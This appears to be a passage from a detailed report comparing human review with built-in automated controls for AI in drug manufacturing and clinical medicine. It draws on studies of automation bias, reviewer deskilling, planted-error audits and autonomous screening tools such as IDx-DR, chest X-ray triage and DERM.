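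The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) sets the same rule for Europe. The preamble of an EU regulation on veterinary medicines, published on EUR-Lex, goes further and says that relying on end testing alone to demonstrate sterility should not be possible.

Parametric release gives supporters of built-in controls a good argument against the claim that a final check is always safer. But it replaced a laboratory test, and people still take part. Annex 17 requires at least two independent systems to check the sterilisation records, which may be two people or a validated computer system plus a person, so the computer takes over only one of the two checks even though the science is well understood.

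The use of parametric release has also remained narrow. It applies only to products sterilised in their final container by moist heat, dry heat or radiation. According to American Pharmaceutical Review, the FDA's drug centre had approved only 12 firms to use it almost three decades after the first US approval. Most had to gain experience with the sterility test before they could stop using it.

Real-time release testing extends the idea to other properties of a medicine. For example, a near-infrared instrument can measure the drug and water content of tablets while a machine presses them, and those measurements may replace tests on the finished tablets. Under Annex 17, the manufacturer must show with scientific evidence that the measurements accurately predict the finished product's properties, and must have a plan for sensor failure. If the real-time results fail or trend towards failure,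 the manufacturer can't use an end-product test to release the batch instead.

EMA's *Guideline on Parametric release* (2022), which covers veterinary medicines, also lets the authority withdraw approval after an inspection or based on other information. For tests other than sterility, the authority may also require some confirmatory testing during a running-in period.

### From monitoring to control

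Advanced process control goes beyond monitoring by adjusting the process while it runs. If sensors show a powder is getting wetter, software might raise the drying temperature before any tablets fail. An operator who once took samples and turned a dial now watches the system. According to the FDA's 2023 discussion paper, several drug manufacturers had reported using versions that combine AI with knowledge of the underlying chemistry and physics.

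Continuous manufacturing adds a physical way to remove bad material. Engineers measure how long material takes to travel through the equipment and how much it mixes on the way. When a sensor detects powder with too little drug, the system can calculate when that powder will reach an exit and divert it from the good product. As Outsourced Pharma's *An Analysis Of ICH Draft Guidance Q13* explains, fast instruments suit this task. With slower laboratory methods, the line may need a holding tank so that the result arrives before the material moves on.

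The same condition applies to any AI control meant to prevent harm. At stage 4 on ISPE's scale, a company therefore needs controls that act before an output takes effect, as well as slower ones that reveal trends.

### Automatic verification of laboratory results

Hospital laboratories provide the closest precedent because their built-in controls replace a person's review of individual results. Traditionally, a specialist checks each blood result before it goes to the doctor. With autoverification, software releases results that pass a set of rules and holds the rest for the specialist.

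*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes four of these rules:

1. The laboratory regularly runs control samples. If their results become unstable and staff can't correct the problem, the software holds patients' results.
2. The software holds any result that the analyser has flagged, for instance because of a clot, an air bubble or too little blood.
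3. It compares the result with a limit range. The team based its ranges on patients' results from 2015 to 2020 and reviewed them with hormone specialists.
4. It compares the result with the patient's previous one. If the difference is larger than a set amount, a person reviews it. This step is called a delta check.

The delta check can catch a swapped sample that every other rule would pass, because the other patient's result may be normal. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* used a limit of 8.5% on the change in a patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. A rise from 7.0 to 7.5, about 7%, would pass the check, while a rise from 7.0 to 7.7, or 10%, would send the result to a person.

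The rules can remove a lot of work. Four versions of the HbA1c system passed between 79% and 84% of 47,887 samples. For blood-clotting tests, *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports an average pass rate of about 79% over 83,699 samples. These pass rates measure saved work but not safety, because a rule that passed every sample, including those with erroneous results, would score 100%.

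The saving also depends on whether the laboratory counts tests or tubes. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the software verified 71.1% of individual tests but only 21% of tubes. One tube usually supplies several tests, and if the software holds even one result, a person has to look at the tube. If each test independently had a 71.1% chance of passing, a tube with five tests would pass all of them only about 18% of the time.

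A drug safety team could have the same experience. Suppose an AI subsystem extracts ten details from each side-effect report, and its controls hold back 5% of the details at random for a person to check. About 40% of the reports would then have at least one detail held back (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Even simple rules don't transfer perfectly between sites. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* compared two versions of a system at 20 laboratories. The improved version raised pass rates at all of them, but at one laboratory it still passed only 43% of reports. The researchers found that false alarms from the delta check had held back some reports there, and they adjusted the system again for that laboratory.

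### Where the comparison with fixed rules may fail

In all of these precedents, specialists can explain why each limit is set where it is. Heat kills spores at a measurable rate, and a patient's HbA1c rarely changes by more than a certain amount between tests. A learned model takes its rules from data, and its developers may not know what those rules are. The FDA's discussion paper notes that as AI methods become more complex, explaining how changes in the inputs affect the outputs gets harder. The paper also found few industry standards or FDA guidance documents for validating models that affect product quality.

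Spores die at a predictable rate during sterilisation, so a manufacturer can measure that rate and calculate a risk of survival far too small to observe directly. No similar law describes a neural network's errors, which limits how much a company can prove about them. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a model makes fewer than one serious error in a million cases, a company would need about three million independent test cases with no serious errors. Those cases would also have to resemble future ones.

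A model's failures can also be harder to detect than a steriliser's. A steriliser with a broken heater shows a low temperature, but a confidently wrong model still passes its confidence threshold, because its confidence score is wrong along with its answer.

Language models make this problem worse. In the opinion piece *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) argues that the draft's approach to confidence fits them badly because their probabilities don't measure factual accuracy. They measure how likely each word is, given the words before it. A false sentence made of familiar phrases can therefore get a higher probability than a true sentence with an unusual drug name. A company could build a separate score for factual accuracy, but it would have to validate that too.

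Supporters reasonably answer that the control doesn't have to be learned just because the model is. A scale that weighs vials stays simple however complicated the camera's neural network becomes, and so does a maximum dose limit. A company can apply fixed controls like these to a model that nobody fully understands, much as autoverification rules catch faulty results without identifying what went wrong in the analyser.

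The case for built-in controls is strongest when the model's output can be checked against something independent of it, such as a weight, a temperature or a patient's earlier result. It is much weaker for tasks such as rating the seriousness of a deviation, which no instrument can measure. A company could check that the form is complete and send every report containing the word "contamination" to a person, but these rules would miss serious events that staff described in other words. To learn whether the ratings are right, the company would still need a qualified person to judge some cases independently.

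## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Checking an AI's answer adds protection only if the reviewer can still recognise a wrong answer after seeing it. Stage 2 of ISPE's scale relies on this ability for every output, and stage 3 relies on it for corrections. People who want a human to decide on every critical output expect reviewers to catch most errors, while those who favour built-in controls expect tired reviewers to miss many. Medical researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice and counting how often the doctors follow it.

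### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, on a standard scale called BI-RADS. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

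When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced group 24.8% and the very experienced group 45.5%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI. The researchers also had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, so the radiologists may have made some of the mistakes anyway.

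A newer experiment altered the answers of an actual AI system. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a team led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. Without telling them, the team shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed 36% of the altered ratings. The least experienced pair followed 42% and the most experienced pair 30%.

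Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each of 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

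Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). This is an average over six cases, but the second group received flawed advice in only three of them. If its scores on the other three were unaffected, it lost about 28 points on the cases with flawed advice.

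All of these physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But a company that relies on awareness training to counter automation bias, as Hubmayr recommends, should expect much of the problem to remain.

The control group also had AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy to well below what they achieved without advice.

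### When the AI overlooks something

A reviewer can accept something false, or fail to notice something the AI left out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human reviewers to AI systems, calls these errors of commission and omission. Omissions may be harder to catch, because the reviewer has no statement to check.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study that tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers. The readers examined cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the tool had missed a cancer. The median reader found 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it.

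The readers handled false alarms better. When the tool had marked a harmless area, they correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time, up from 21% when they worked alone.

In an opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane says he thinks the readers narrowed their visual search because the tool had reassured them. But the measured changes were small. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. This alone seems unlikely to explain a 32-point drop. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it.

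Staff who check AI-processed side-effect reports face both wrong entries and missing ones. If the model enters the wrong drug, the reviewer can compare that field with the original report. If the model leaves out a second drug mentioned in the report, every field on the screen may be correct, and the reviewer will find the omission only by reading the whole report. A company that measures how many wrong entries its staff catch would therefore not know how many omissions they catch.

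### Errors the AI makes by itself

In the experiments with planted errors, between 30% and 50% of the relevant advice was wrong. A deployed system with that error rate would soon be withdrawn. Reviewers who see an error once in a hundred cases may become less watchful than the participants in these trials, or the errors they see may be cruder and easier to spot. Studies that count the errors an AI makes on its own give some evidence on this, but their results vary widely.

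*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI displayed a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. Of those 120, 12 (a tenth) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The definition may leave out mistakes the pathologist would have made without the AI.

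The readers in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* did much worse. The AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in about 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in at least that share of its false alarms.

The share of errors that reviewers catch can also vary within one study. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

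| Task | Reported by | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | What reviewers did with the wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms with a simulated AI | Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, on purpose | Gave a wrong rating in 55% to 80% of cases, depending on experience |
| Rating mammograms with altered AI ratings | AuntMinnieEurope | 30%, on purpose | Followed 36% when they saw the AI's rating first |
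| Finding cancers with a marking tool | AuntMinnie | 47%, through the choice of cases | Missed 61% of the cancers that the tool had missed, against 29% without the tool |
| Reading fetal ultrasound images | *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* | 12%, the AI's own errors | Followed about 70% or more |
| Diagnosing lung tissue | *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2%, the AI's own errors | Adopted a wrong answer, with harm, in 10% |

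The last column mixes different measures, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the range is too wide for a company to apply a published catch rate to its own reviewers. Part of the variation may come from how hard the answers are to check. People defer to an AI more when they can't easily confirm its output, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A reviewer can compare a drug's name with the original report in seconds, but judging whether a deviation is high-risk takes nearly as much work as classifying it from scratch.

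### Reviewers can also make a good answer worse

AI help often improves doctors' results on average, even when it misleads them in some cases. In the fetal ultrasound study, AI raised a standard measure of the readers' overall accuracy from 68.9% to 90.0%. This is a good reason to give doctors the tool, but a company deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to know whether the AI and a reviewer together do better than the AI alone.

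*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compares an AI alone with radiologists who could consult it as they wished, when looking for fractures in 959 patients. The radiologists found 37 fractures that the AI had missed, but they missed 57 that it had found. They raised fewer false alarms than the AI. Overall, the AI was right in 94.1% of cases and the radiologists were right in 93.4%.

Other research has reached similar conclusions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. However, doctors working with AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion about teams of physicians and AI. Medical Economics also mentions that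 people, especially experts, often override algorithms they know to be more accurate.

These comparisons weaken the claim that a human check can only help, but they don't show that hospitals should remove it. Average accuracy counts a missed hairline fracture in a toe the same as a missed fracture in the neck. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if they prevent the most serious errors, and the figures don't measure whether they do.

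### Why a low correction rate is ambiguous

The fracture study may also have missed errors that the AI and the radiologists both made. The AI made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76, for a total of 144, which is exactly the number of cases in which they disagreed. So the results include no case out of 1,143 in which both were wrong. That would be surprising, and the researchers may have looked closely for errors only where the two disagreed.

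A company that judges its reviewers by how often they correct the model has the same difficulty, since a low correction rate can mean either a good model or inattentive reviewers. Stockton and colleagues suggest that a company could respond to such a signal by training reviewers more or by moving to a higher autonomy stage. One manager could therefore strengthen the human check and another remove it on the basis of the same number.

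The accuracy of reviewers' corrections also doesn't show how many errors they miss. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. That count leaves out any instances in which the AI was wrong and most of the radiologists agreed with it.

Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. In the fetal ultrasound study, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% when they had the AI, but they accepted most of its mistakes. The draft Annex 22's requirement to monitor operators' consistency has the same weakness, because a team that approved everything would be perfectly consistent. The manufacturer also needs to measure whether the decisions are right.

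### Does routine use of AI weaken the reviewer?

Skilled reviewers may become less skilled after AI is introduced. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all experienced in examining the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

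Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The difference is six percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

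The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. That freed capacity at the centres, which took more patients from their waiting lists and performed nearly twice as many examinations. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the two groups or the busier schedule. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could be partly because those earlier rates were high by chance.

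On days with AI in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. The difference could be due to different patients, heavier workloads, or a real decline that the AI only partly made up for.

Two other studies found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After its removal,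 their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may occur while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided detection* (2025) counts against this explanation. At a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years.

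The evidence on skill loss is therefore mixed. All three studies measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, not how well they notice an AI's mistakes. A factory that plans to return to manual inspection if its AI fails would learn more from regularly testing its own inspectors without AI than from these studies.

### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced overreliance on AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

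Having radiologists make an initial reading before they see the AI's rating doesn't reliably stop them from adopting its errors. In Pesapane's experiment, half of the altered AI ratings appeared only after the radiologist had made an initial reading. Radiologists still changed a correct reading to match the AI's wrong one in 34% of those cases, only slightly less than the 36% in which they followed the AI after seeing its rating first.

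Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) show in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that a model's answer can lead people into errors even after they have committed to their own. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

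In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the sources weren't assigned at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, a reviewer who checks whether a citation exists and seems relevant may end up more confident in a false answer.

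A drug safety specialist who processes each report before looking at the AI's version saves no time. This method is better suited to a sample of cases, where the specialist's independent answers also give the company something to compare the AI's answers with.

### Explanations and second ratings

Designers often add an explanation so that reviewers can see why the AI reached its answer. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed the AI's wrong ratings about half as often when they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. The rate fell from 36% to 18% when they saw the AI's rating before reading the mammograms, and from 34% to 17% when they read the mammograms first. However, the heatmaps always came in the third session, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice, so practice may have contributed. Pesapane also warns residents that a heatmap can make a wrong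 assessment more convincing.

Other experiments found no such benefit. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove this loss. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers, though the estimates were extremely imprecise.

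*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the answer much easier than doing the task. This may reconcile these results. A link to the exact sentence from which a model took a drug's name would make checking much easier. A paragraph explaining why a deviation is minor probably wouldn't, because the reviewer would still have to assess the deviation to know whether the paragraph was right.

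Another approach is to tell reviewers which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial again used six cases, with deliberate errors in the AI's advice on three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The scores and colours came from averaging the ratings of three other language models.

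The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. If the traffic light caused most of the improvement, the physicians benefited from an automated check that directed their attention. Such a check would give little protection against an error that all the models share, and a green light on a wrong answer might make reviewers less careful.

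### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A company can also measure its own reviewers with planted errors, as these researchers did with doctors. Suppose it slips 50 wrong proposals into a quality team's normal work over several months, and the team catches 30. The measured catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

The company can use this catch rate to estimate the AI's error rate, which is roughly the share of outputs that reviewers rightly correct divided by the share of errors they catch. If reviewers correct 1.2% of real outputs and catch 60% of errors, the AI is wrong in about 2% of cases, and 0.8% of all outputs are errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers had caught only 12% of the planted errors, the same 1.2% correction rate would mean that the AI was wrong in 10% of cases.

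The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Absurd proposals would make the team look better than it is. The company should plant omissions as well as false statements, and it needs a dependable way to remove every planted error before it reaches a real record. None of the trials above tested whether regularly planting errors keeps reviewers alert, so the evidence supports the practice more for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

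Pesapane recommends a form of monitoring that takes less work, in which the radiologist writes one line every time they overrule the AI or change their mind because of it. After a year, the notes would show where the tool tends to fail in that department. They can't include errors that nobody noticed, but a company could use them to decide which kinds of case to sample more heavily.

### Errors that show only in a trend

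All of these experiments tested clinicians, so their figures may not apply to a quality team or a filling line. The faulty deviation tool described in Pharmaceutical Online is a manufacturing case, but a consultant's account is weaker evidence than a trial. Only a comparison by site exposed that tool's error, and most of the remedies above could have missed it.

For example, planted errors might have shown that the quality team was good at spotting a misclassified deviation at the sterile site, but the company would have learned nothing from that about the packaging site.

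A trend can take months or years to appear. Suppose 10% of deviations across the company are high-risk. If the packaging site were typical, the chance of seeing no high-risk rating in 30 deviations would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At five deviations a month, that warning would take six months to appear. If only 1% of deviations were high-risk, an equally strong warning would require about 300 deviations, or five years at the same rate. Trend reviews therefore work best for common errors and busy sites, and they come too late for errors that have already happened.

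The trend is also only a warning, because a packaging site may really have fewer serious deviations than a site that makes sterile products. To find out, someone who knows packaging would have to rate a set of the packaging site's past deviations without seeing the tool's answers.

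## Do built-in controls catch the errors when people stop checking each output?

Some clinics already let an AI clear patients without a specialist reading their results, and some drug factories let one accept vials without an inspector seeing them. The most dangerous errors are among the patients and vials the AI passes, because nobody will correct them in routine work. Researchers have to find these errors some other way, such as through a second examination, a biopsy or a cancer diagnosis years later.

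The table shows what has replaced the human reader in five uses. ISPE has not rated the medical systems, so their stages here are based on its definitions.

| Use | ISPE stage | What replaces the reader | What people still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | 4 | An image-quality check and a low threshold for referral | Unreadable images and patients with suspected disease |
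| Reporting normal chest X-rays | 1 in a large NHS trial, 2 at a Dutch hospital, 4 if no doctor confirms the result | A strict threshold for calling an X-ray normal | Every X-ray that the AI doesn't call normal |
| Assessing suspicious skin lesions | 2 with a doctor's second read, 4 without | Exclusion rules, an image-quality check, and a rule that picks the most serious diagnosis that fits | Lesions that may be cancerous or precancerous, and any that the AI can't assess |
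| Reading mammograms in the MASAI trial | 2 | A risk score, which replaces one of two readers for most women | Every mammogram |
| Inspecting vials | 4 | Limits based on known defects, and monitoring of overall results | Flagged cases and trends |

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment often prevents blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to diagnose this damage without a doctor reading the photographs of the eye. The trial behind that decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. It compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had wider photographs and retinal scans.

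IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the 198 participants with more than mild disease, just above the 85% it had to beat, and missed about 25 of them. It correctly cleared 90.7% of the others and could analyse the photographs of 96.1% of participants.

A German hospital had far more trouble getting readable photographs. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the software on 875 inpatients without drops to widen their pupils, because a screening service with no eye doctor might have to work that way. Staff could get no image for 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the images of another 228 (26.1%). More than a third would have needed a person. The protocol didn't let staff retake rejected images, so a clinic that allows this might do better.

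The failure rate depended on the equipment and on who was using it. Staff using one of the two camera models got no image for 40% of their 47 patients. One nurse got no image for 15.8% of patients and another for 3.3%. A medical student's share of unreadable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

Staff got no image for 37% of the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye. Sending patients without images to an eye doctor protects them, but a study that leaves them out makes the software look more accurate than the screening service is. This omission is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their results.

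When IDx-DR gave the German patients a result, it rated the disease as milder than an eye doctor's examination did in 26 cases, or 4.8%. In ten of those, its grade matched the patient's healthier eye. Compared with ophthalmologists' grades of the same photographs, the software underrated only 0.9%. Much of the gap probably comes from damage the photographs didn't show, and an image-quality check can't detect damage outside the frame.

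For the same reason, the perfect agreement reported in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* is less reassuring than it seems. IDx-DR found no retinopathy in 795 of 1,350 patients, and two retina specialists agreed with all 795 results. But the specialists judged the same photographs as IDx-DR, so they would also have missed anything the camera missed.

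### Sampling 600,000 screenings in India

Google's retinopathy software, ARDA, has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampled review of the software in use, in which three ophthalmologists graded each of about 400 images drawn at random every quarter.

Across 4,537 images, ARDA correctly graded 97.0% of the cases of severe or proliferative disease, the two worst grades. It rated four others as moderate, which still led to a referral, so every patient with severe or proliferative disease was referred. The sample contained only 146 such cases, so the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. ARDA failed to refer 3.7% of patients in the wider group with sight-threatening disease, which also includes swelling at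 the centre of the retina.

The study has limitations. The researchers left out images on which the graders couldn't agree, which were probably among the hardest. At most kinds of site, an ophthalmologist also examined the patients or reviewed their cases remotely, and only the diabetes clinics relied on ARDA alone. Many of the authors worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

A sample of 400 is also slow to reveal a decline, because it contains only about 13 severe cases. If ARDA's sensitivity for those cases fell from 97% to 85%, a quarter's sample would still have a 12% chance of containing no missed severe cases (0.85¹³), and one or two misses could be mistaken for chance. The published figures combine four and a half years of samples, which could hide a bad quarter.

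At a community health centre in Moga, also in India, an image-quality check failed almost completely. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade, 21 of them in people with cataracts. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that the software rejected only four of those 50 eyes (8%) and graded the rest. It also detected only 26.5% of the cases of swelling at the centre of the retina. Because the check let bad images through, the software could read 99.5% of images, and a manager who saw that figure might have thought the centre was doing much better than the German hospital.

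Manufacturers can prevent some failures by retesting a system before they change its equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the maker of IDx-DR adapted its system to a handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view. The maker then ran a new study at eight US primary care sites. A clinic that connected a different camera on its own would not have this kind of evidence.

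### Chest X-rays that nobody would read

Hospitals take large numbers of chest X-rays, and many show nothing wrong. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model silently at five NHS hospital sites for a year while radiologists reported every X-ray as usual. The model called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. Experts reviewed its disagreements with the radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses.

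About 0.25% of the X-rays the AI called normal, or one in 400, were misses. A hospital deciding whether to stop reading those X-rays needs this rate, because only they would have gone unread. The reported miss rate of 0.05% is lower because it divides the 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays.

A silent trial can count the AI's misses without exposing patients to them, but this one couldn't count abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologists missed. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with their reports, and after two rounds of human review the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 relevant findings missing from the reports, or about one for every 700 X-rays. The AI would therefore be replacing a reader who also makes mistakes, but the two studies counted misses differently, so their rates don't show whether people or the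 AI do better.

A threshold strict enough to keep misses rare also limits how much work the AI can save. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which the AI detected more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a Copenhagen study in which the AI could have correctly cleared 7.8% of all X-rays. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* estimates a 15% reduction in workload.

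UK radiation rules require a human operator to sign each report, so hospitals there can't yet use these systems without a reader. The Dutch hospital in the table, Leiden University Medical Centre, tested a product called ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays. Its vendor, Oxipit, reports in *Transforming radiology workflows* that ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them with 99.9% sensitivity, but a physician still validates each result. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups so that healthy patients can go home quickly, but it gives no error rate.

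When radiologists stop reading normal X-rays, a hospital also loses the audits that compare one reader's reports with another's. Nash and colleagues warn that a model's performance can drift when the patients, scanners, diagnostic criteria or reporting standards change. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. At one miss in 400 X-rays, even a hospital that sampled 400 a month would need many months to notice that the miss rate had doubled.

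### Skin lesions cleared by AI in the NHS

The NHS has gone further with skin cancer. Staff photograph a suspicious lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and software called DERM gives it one of seven labels. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the picture. Cases with any other label go to a dermatologist.

NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, approved DERM for three years while the NHS collects more evidence. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), about a quarter of lesions on the pathway are not eligible for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms. NICE requires a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin, because the studies included few people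 from these groups.

An independent study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), tested what the second read adds. It followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in North West England. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 519 of them, including 208 whose images DERM couldn't use. They discharged 231 of the other 311 and called in 80 for an appointment. Thirty-five of those appointments led to biopsies, which found four cancers that DERM had labelled benign.

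If DERM would have discharged all 311, it missed a cancer in about one of every 78. Three of the four missed cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. The true number could be higher because the 231 patients the reviewers discharged didn't have biopsies. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that removing the human check may be premature.

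They also found that DERM's caution makes many of its labels wrong. When a lesion could be more than one thing, DERM picks the most serious, which makes it less likely to discharge a cancer. Among 318 biopsied lesions, it gave the exact diagnosis in 28.6%, against 61.6% for the dermatologists. This caution protects patients whom no doctor reviews, but it could lead dermatologists to make errors with the patients they do see, if they trust the label too much.

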